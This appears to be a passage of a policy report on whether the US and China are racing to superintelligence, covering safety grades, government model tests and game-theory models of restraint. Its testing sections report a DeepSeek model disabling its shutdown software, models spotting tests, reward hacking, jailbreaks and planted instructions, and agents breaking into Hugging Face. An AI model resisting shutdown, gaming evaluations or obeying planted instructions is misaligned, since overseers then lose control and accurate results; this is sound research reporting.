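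Many Americans have filled that gap with beliefs about China's character. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen plainly expressed mistrust of China's intent, writing that it saw AI simply as a means of authoritarian control over its population and that the greatest risk of AI was a Chinese victory. Andreessen also wanted governments to leave AI companies alone, and his firm invested in them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for an American lead in AI in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wrote that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He also took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Rendall and colleagues recount that he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, then set up an international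 safety regime from a position of strength.

This plan needs a lead only if China would keep going while the United States slowed down. Aschenbrenner argued at length that China could compete, for instance by stealing American research and building power stations quickly. These are reasons to think China could race, but they don't establish whether it would refuse to stop.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Within days the journalist Garrison Lovely replied that China hawks were manufacturing an arms race. The commission's comparison was awkward because the original Manhattan Project was started out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and that fear proved mistaken.

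The next administration was more emphatic. In May 2025 an interviewer asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up enslaved to AI that China controlled. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, took the contest for granted and declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A White House report on science in July 2026 said that the United States had not faced a challenger like China even in the Cold War, because the Soviet economy was so much smaller.

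Companies have found it useful to invoke the race with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material in training by warning that the rules would hurt the United States in that race. Whatever OpenAI believed about China, it had an obvious commercial reason to want the material.

The US government's actions have also been less consistent than its language. It repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That is a reasonable argument about market share, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the world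 within a few years.

### What Chinese observers assume about the United States

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A year later the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported safety testing and human control of AI. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains. It named no country, but it was clearly aimed at the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

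Chinese commentators have been blunter. In Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the journal *Beijing Cultural Review* introduces a Chinese translation of a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In its preface, the journal argues that the United States has long controlled much of the world's computing, finance and communications and can use that control as a weapon, citing the software and services Russia lost after invading Ukraine. It concludes that because cheap Chinese AI threatens this position, American hawks list one "security threat" after another to persuade their government to suppress China.

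One journal's preface is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, and it concerns American warnings about Chinese products more than proposals to slow down. But a reader who accepted its view would have little reason to trust such proposals. A general slowdown in 2026 would have left American companies ahead.

American officials have supplied much of the evidence for the Chinese view. The Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance". Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States win first and then oversee everyone's safety, which is close to what a suspicious Chinese reader would expect from an American safety proposal. The think tank's report recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release and that allies act together on the results. That would also make safety testing a way to compete for customers.

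The suspicion that safety is a tool of American dominance is mistaken when it extends to concern about safety in general. If safety were mainly such a tool, the officials who most want dominance should support it most. The Trump administration has instead cited competition with China as a reason to avoid regulation. Rendall and colleagues, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, write about catastrophic risk to argue against the United States racing.

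Beijing has a separate fear about what American AI might do to China. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, described it in September 2026. That April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. The head of China's main security agency then issued a rare warning that adversaries could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, citing recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American security company also used AI to build an experimental tool for breaking into accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. The company did not release the tool, but China could see what such systems made possible.

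### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as concluding in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it. But much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats.

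A race can be real even if lobbyists exaggerate it, so Rendall and colleagues also look at China's behaviour. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. But a government can hide a major weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A superintelligence project would probably be harder to hide, because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, but a government could disguise it as ordinary business.

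The best contrary evidence comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a three-stage roadmap to artificial superintelligence. He described AGI as only a starting point, and his last stage was AI that improves itself. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to computing and AI over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept DeepSeek on its list of companies partly because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research", although none of DeepSeek's models ranked among the ten most capable at the time of selection. Chan agrees that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

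Wu was speaking at a conference for customers of Alibaba's cloud business, where a grand vision helps to sell computing. But American executives who promise superintelligence are also selling something, and anyone who treats their promises as proof that the United States is racing should treat Wu's as proof that China is. It is more useful to distinguish a company's ambition from a state's programme, and so far there is little evidence of a Chinese state programme.

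According to Chan, Chinese companies believe that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, because they have limited computing power and progress is slower. Policymakers seem to agree, and they concentrate on securing supplies of chips and other components and on spreading AI through the economy. Chinese companies are still racing to narrow the gap with their American competitors, but they do not necessarily expect the winner to dominate the world.

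This could change. If Beijing came to share the American belief in a decisive advantage, it would not be starting far behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The think tank's report put China's lag at 3 to 12 months.

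The way Chinese companies release their models also fits poorly with a bid for dominance. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. A country that expected to win a decisive advantage would be unlikely to give its best systems to its rivals. But a company that is behind may publish its weights to win users and stop once it is ahead, so these releases are better evidence about the present than about the future.

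### What a lack of alarm means

American AI leaders talk far more about human extinction than Chinese ones do. Chan's account shows why it may be a mistake to conclude from this that Chinese developers are reckless. Even a responsible developer will be fairly calm about a danger it thinks is distant.

Suppose an observer thinks a Chinese developer is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and that a reckless one would certainly stay quiet about the risk of extinction. If a careful developer would also stay quiet nine times in ten, because it thinks the danger is far away, its silence should raise the observer's estimate of recklessness only from 50% to about 53%. An observer who assumes that a careful developer would share American fears, and would stay quiet only two times in ten, would raise the estimate to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is the same as in the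 earlier example of a frightened rival.

A company that wrongly believes a threat is ten years away will not prepare for it, which is dangerous even if the company has good intentions. So Chan's point weakens the claim that Chinese developers' silence shows bad character more than it weakens the fear that they may be unready.

According to Chan, the Chinese government worries most about AI that produces deepfakes of leaders, contradicts its position on Taiwan, makes users psychologically dependent or causes unrest. Developers must register most new models for the public and submit them to a series of government tests before release. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* notes that many Chinese safeguards are therefore not voluntary. Americans would be wrong to assume that China lets its developers release whatever they like. But a model can pass tests for political content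 and still help someone attack a computer network.

Chinese officials have also grown more concerned. In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. That month OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Chinese state media covered the attack widely. The attack gives Beijing some reason to doubt American competence, just as Washington doubts China's.

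### Do Chinese developers take less care?

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F nothing. Four of the six areas appear here with the overall scores:

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
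|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

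The American-owned companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to its grade.

The Chinese companies do worst where grades depend on what a company publishes. All three got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. Grades for current harms depend more on how released models behave and on known incidents, and in this area Z.ai and Alibaba ranked just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing may get the same grade as one that does not test.

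The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies. It gave its reviewers an account of Chinese regulation, and one reviewer, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. But half of the ten indicators for information sharing measure whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, such as reporting to the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. On two of those five, companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it may judge the whole industry harshly, though this would not obviously favour American companies. It criticises them too, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

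The evidence against Chinese developers is clearest on disclosure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a study by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results published by the day of release. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests for all three of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control.

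The 3.6% figure sounds worse than it is. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted 116 research models and did not treat results for a main model as covering its other versions and sizes. The firm warned against using its numbers to rank companies by safety, and said that missing results did not prove that a company had run no tests. It gave no figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some major releases, but their percentages might also be low if someone counted every small version since 2021.

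### Tests of the models themselves

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by testing released models directly. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, testers planted instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow the instructions, for example by sending phishing emails.

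CAISI has an evident interest in the result. The AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and part of its job is to help secure American leadership. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hailed an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is reasonable to study but is a separate question from safety.

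Its July 2026 test of GLM-5.2 had more mixed results, which suggests that CAISI does not simply find what its government would like. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

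*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, found a similar weakness in Moonshot's latest model: its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The model was less capable than the best American models, which gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while it did so in none. But it completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, so its weak safeguards were a practical concern. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

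These comparisons mix two questions, whether a company is careless and whether it publishes its weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models the same way. CAISI tested the American companies' own models through their online services, which still had their extra filters switched on in the 2026 safeguard tests. Z.ai and DeepSeek may also run filters on their own services, which tests on CAISI's servers would miss.

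If the concern is terrorism, the downloaded version is the right one to test, because terrorists can also download it and remove the remaining safeguards. Publishing a capable model's weights is also a safety decision for which a company is responsible, but some American companies do this too.

Tests from December 2026 help to separate a model's openness from its developer's nationality. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how Gray Swan, an American AI safety start-up, compared many companies' models in the same scenarios. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, attackers compromised two of Google's newest closed models less than 3% of the time within 15 attempts. The most vulnerable model, at 94.3%, was an open one from Nvidia, which is also American.

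Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's best model did this 0.8% of the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Open models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, as were Nvidia's. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, two closed American models did even worse: xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has developed other tests with Nvidia and has a business interest in demand for AI safety.

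Chinese testers have found faults in Chinese models too. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model, carried out in October 2026 by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with roots in Tsinghua University. The model was safer than earlier versions, but when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun said it had received no money or special access from DeepSeek. Its chief executive told the state newspaper Global Times, in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, that the problems were common to large AI models. A Chinese company has reasons to say this in such a newspaper, but OpenAI's July incident suggests he was right.

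Other Chinese specialists have tried to set standards. In July 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, including biological misuse and loss of control. This is good evidence that some Chinese experts take such risks seriously, but companies are not required to follow the framework. Concordia needs good relations with Chinese developers and officials to do its work, which may soften its criticism of them.

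### What outsiders cannot see

None of these tests covers unreleased systems, which raise the greatest fears. A company might use a powerful new model internally for months, to write code or design the next model, before anyone else could examine it. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to such internal use. It indicated that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use within the company.

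Outsiders also know little about how well companies protect their weights from theft, and the institute has to assume that companies' own reports are true. Government and military projects are even harder to examine. Even testing a released model can mislead, because Fangcun found that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

Open weights make Chinese models easier to study than closed American ones, because outsiders can run them and examine their internals without the company's permission. This helps outsiders judge a released model, but it reveals almost nothing about how companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai handle models still in development. Washington knows as little about those practices as Beijing knows about Anthropic's.

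### Which suspicions hold up

Washington has good reason to think that Chinese developers publish less about safety and that several of their released models are easier to misuse than the best American ones. The evidence contradicts the stronger belief that carelessness is a Chinese trait. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, and American models produced some of the worst results in Gray Swan's tests. An American company's least careful rival may therefore be another American company.

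There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. The claim could still be true, since some Chinese companies say they want to build it and a secret programme is possible. But the people who based policy on the claim in 2024 and 2025 relied mostly on what China could do and on their view of its character.

We don't know whether China would agree to a pause, because by mid-2026 neither government was publicly known to have offered the other a definite one that both could verify. China has joined some modest international statements. It signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which the United States refused to sign, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China gave up little in either case, so these steps are weak evidence of what it would concede. Chan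 doubts that China would accept a slowdown while it thinks the danger is remote and is trying to catch up. If he is right, American pessimists may be correct that China would refuse but wrong about why. The reason matters because evidence of danger might persuade a government that sees no emergency, while one that wants to dominate would probably still refuse.

Beijing is right that American leaders want to stay ahead, since they have said so repeatedly, and that some Americans use safety and security as arguments for holding China back. It has much less reason to dismiss the safety concerns as a trick, and Chinese officials' own warnings about losing control of AI suggest that they no longer entirely dismiss them.

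## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma? The debate since 2024

American officials often defend speed by saying that China would not stop if the United States did. How much this belief matters depends on what the United States would do if it expected China to stop. If it would race anyway, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust in China would not change its decision. If it would hold back, the contest is a trust dilemma, and whether it expects China to stop can decide the outcome. Several models published since 2024 differ on which dilemma describes the race, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely.

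### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose that A and B each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These invented payoffs make a trust dilemma, the kind of game that Jervis used to analyse the security dilemma. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. A then expects:

- from holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

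For A, holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* is 2/3 or more. If A puts *p* at 60%, it expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though it likes mutual restraint best. B may be willing to hold back, but it will do so only if it trusts A. A may therefore race solely because it doubts that B trusts it.

Raising the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for any *p*, so A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

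A side also needs less trust to hold back if being left behind is less harmful. Suppose a side that holds back alone in the original game gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because it could catch up quickly or sabotage the rival's project. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 1, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A still needs some trust unless holding back alone is at least as good as a mutual race.

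### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap* in December 2024, a month after a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. They accept two beliefs that make racing to build superintelligence attractive: that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival. They argue that the same beliefs make racing ruinous.

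If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States built it. The United States could avoid that danger if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to be careful. A rival will keep up if it can steal the research, and has more reason to attack if it can't.

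A system able to overpower the strongest armies would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that so large an advantage would probably require a very rapid rise in capability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed fully under control, the company, official or agency in charge of it could overpower the rest of the country, so winning the race might end the American democracy that the system was built to defend.

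They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, and would race only if it expected the other to. Their argument doesn't assume that states put humanity first, as the physicist Arthur Compton did when he said that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind.

How much trust this requires is less clear. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, even if China keeps control, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would too. The paper also has a table of payoffs for a trust dilemma. When they are read in the order that makes the game a trust dilemma, the required confidence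 is only 1/9, or about 11%.

The other dangers explain part of the difference. If the risks of war and of losing democracy raised the total danger of building from 10% to 30%, the United States would need to be only 70% confident. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They are right if the risks of racing are as large as they believe, but a government that accepted only the 10% figure would need very good inspections.

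They also suggest that two states might trust each other simply because each knows the other is rational. That knowledge is not enough, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium of a trust dilemma, and a rational state will race if it expects its rival to race. Each state needs some reason to expect restraint from the other, and inspections can provide one without changing either side's payoffs.

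### When the danger outweighs the prize

A model from RAND, an American research organisation, shows how the same contest can become either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. A country that develops carefully has less than an even chance of beating one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

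A country gains *g* by accelerating, before it counts the danger. If being first is worth 8 more than being second, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerated one, *g* is (0.5 − 0.25) × 8 = 2. If the harm from the danger, *c*, is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more than 2, they are in a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, the confidence each needs in the other is *g*/*c*, which is 50% when *c* is 4 and only 10% when *c* is 20.

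A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, but only for a country that thinks its rival might hold back. If the rival is certain to accelerate, both countries bear *c* whatever the first country does, and holding back would only make that country more likely to lose.

Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game in which the countries choose a lasting strategy and AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. Even a contest that would be a prisoner's dilemma in a single round can then support restraint, if careful development has a higher payoff before AGI arrives. If *g* exceeds *c* by 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the payoff per round from careful development needs to be only about 0.11 higher than that from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it needs to be 1 higher. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems to get closer. In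 another RAND model, from Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, accumulating shared risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, defines restraint as building no superintelligence at all. The contest becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes a threshold, which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of disaster was well above 50%. His figure would be right only if disaster were no worse than winning is good.

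The post adds that the crossover does not depend on how bad losing would be. This is correct, but fear of losing still affects how much trust is needed. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. In this model, a state needs to be about 44% confident that its rival will show restraint if losing is as bad as winning is good, and about 62% confident if losing is three times as bad. Mistrust of a rival's intent can therefore cause a race without turning the contest into a prisoner's dilemma.

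In the RAND model, by contrast, fear of losing can change which game the countries are playing, because even if both are careful, they still compete and one loses. An agreement to build carefully therefore leaves that fear in place, while an agreement to build nothing removes it for as long as the agreement holds.

Aschenbrenner's case against treaties, which the LessWrong post quotes, draws on both games. He called any arms control around superintelligence "extremely unstable" because of the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others would do so. If the incentive is large enough, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But fear alone could break an agreement in a trust dilemma, so he could be right about treaties even if the post is right about which dilemma the race is.

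### Four outcomes in one model

Roussel and colleagues published a fuller model as a preprint in May 2026. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and a pause means developing with every precaution. The outcome depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
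- the cost of a disaster, compared with a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead in capability count for less

If the winner raced, its system causes a disaster with a probability of 15%. If it paused, the risk is zero. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in one of which between 38 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The figure is a judgement, since typical estimates for extinction itself are nearer 5%. Four outcomes are possible:

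| Outcome | What the states do | Does mistrust of the rival's restraint decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause. | No. At least one state would pause whatever the other did, and the other then pauses too. |
| Preemption | Both race. | No. At least one state would race whatever the other did, and the other then races too. |
| Trust | Both pause or both race. | Yes. Each does what it expects the other to do. |
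| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races. | No. The leader expects this and pauses anyway. |

The paper's formulas also show how much trust each level of danger requires. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, with uncertainty at the lower of the paper's two settings, they give:

| Cost of disaster | Outcome | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | No amount is enough |
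| 2 | Trust | 79% |
| 3 | Trust | 48% |
| 5 | Trust | 20% |
| 8 | Trust | 3% |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | None |

Mistrust is decisive only when the cost is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and it matters most near the bottom of that range. Near the top, a state would race only if it were almost sure that its rival would race.

The Trust outcome disappears once one state's lead is so large that it would win about 79% of the time if both made the same choice. If the lead raises that chance to 88%, both states race when the cost of disaster is below about 1.4, although the leader does so only because the laggard would race anyway. Both pause when the cost is above about 3.6. Between those values, the outcome is Subversion. The leader is then right to mistrust the laggard, but it can be careful and does not need to outrun it.

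The winner's advantage includes hostility between the states, so it can also reflect mistrust of intent. Suppose the states are again equal and the cost of disaster is 1. If each regards the other's victory as total defeat, with an advantage of 1, the result is Preemption. If the advantage is 0.7, the result is Trust. So the belief that a rival would use its victory to dominate can create a contest in which assurances about restraint are useless until that belief changes.

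The model probably makes pausing look too attractive, because real precautions would not eliminate the risk. It also describes uncertainty partly as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its formulas somebody always wins. The uncertainty variable instead measures how little a lead matters, the opposite of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the new government safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a disaster. Much of this evidence is American or British, and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

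### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

David Tan, a finance researcher, first released his model in December 2025. In its revised version, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers two players close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a disaster *D*. In the simplest case, in which the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

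- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player prefers to go first if *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. If *I* is 10 and *π* is 0.8, it deploys for any prize above 12.5. But with *D* at 100, deployment is worth its risks only if the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Raising *D* to 1,000 makes the region larger, because the upper limit rises to 262.5 while players still deploy for any prize above 12.5.

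The cancellation is exact only if the player thinks both systems are equally safe. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. With *D* at 100, it would deploy even for a prize of zero, to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. When players mistrust their rivals' competence, those who fear a catastrophe most can therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. If the player instead thinks its rival's system is 90% likely to be safe, it will wait until the prize exceeds 25.

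### The assumption that separates the models

The models differ over whether holding back makes a disaster less likely:

| Model | Restraint when the rival also holds back | Restraint when the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Removes the added danger | Changes nothing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Removes the danger | Lowers the risk from 15% to about 12% for equal states |
| Tan | Not an option in the main comparison | Changes nothing if the systems are equally safe |

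In the Roussel model, a careful state has about an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races. There is no disaster if the careful state wins, so even this chance makes restraint worthwhile when a disaster would be very harmful. In Tan's comparison, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer.

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate. But that assumption rules out trust from the start. His result therefore applies to a trust dilemma in which all trust has gone, and does not show that trust could never have made a difference. If neither player deployed, neither would suffer the disaster, and its size would matter again.

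The result could still describe real governments. A warning that superintelligence is even more dangerous than expected will not deter a state convinced that its rival will never stop. The state would first need evidence that the rival might stop. Tan thinks inspections would slow the race while both sides were far from AGI, but could speed it up near the end if the side that was behind learned that it was about to lose.

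He therefore favours guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, which is another way to make losing less painful. With the figures above and *D* at 100, a share of 40% would make the players wait as long as someone who counted the harm to both. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise, so the scheme works only if the loser trusts the winner's intentions.

### Doubts about decisive advantage

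All these results depend on how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. An AI might overpower a rival 15 steps behind it in capability but not one a single step behind, and a lead that large may be hard to get. Military strength also depends on having many drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. A country that is behind can copy or steal the leader's models, and companies cannot yet keep out the most capable government hackers.

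AI that rapidly improves itself could still open up a large gap between countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such progress would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and if that happened, no country would have the advantage. They call none of these points conclusive, and the evidence on one is mixed, because better AI could also help companies defend their models against theft.

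The paper turns its prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in stages. It first lowers the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers, but a lone racer still does best. It then lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because of doubts about decisive advantage. The paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, a state would still have to be completely certain that its rival would hold back before holding back itself, since racing does just as well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races.

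The benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research, have the largest effect, raising the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and lowering the confidence needed to 1/3. The paper warns against reading much into its numbers beyond their order. Even so, doubts about decisive advantage may not be enough to stop a race if states see nothing to gain from working together.

Such doubts also weaken part of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. If winning the race would not bring domination, a rival would have less reason to start a war to prevent the win. States would have less reason to race for superintelligence, but also less to fear from racing, and they could continue their ordinary competition for markets and influence.

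### What could show which game states think they are in

Racing alone is poor evidence of which game states are playing, because in both games they race when they expect their rivals to. Their behavior when they believe a rival is holding back is more informative. The United States stayed out of biological weapons even when it was almost certain that the Soviet Union was cheating, which looks most like Safe Harmony. It finished the atomic bomb after the German threat had faded, but it was also fighting Japan. There is no comparable case for AI, because Washington has never publicly accepted that China might not be racing to superintelligence. If it accepted this and still sped up, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, or motives that have little to do with China.

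Leaders' statements are ambiguous. Vance doubted that the United States could pause because China might not. Someone in a trust dilemma would reason this way, but Vance did not promise to pause if China did. The AI Action Plan's insistence on winning fits a prisoner's dilemma better, although a government might say the same to voters and investors whatever it believed.

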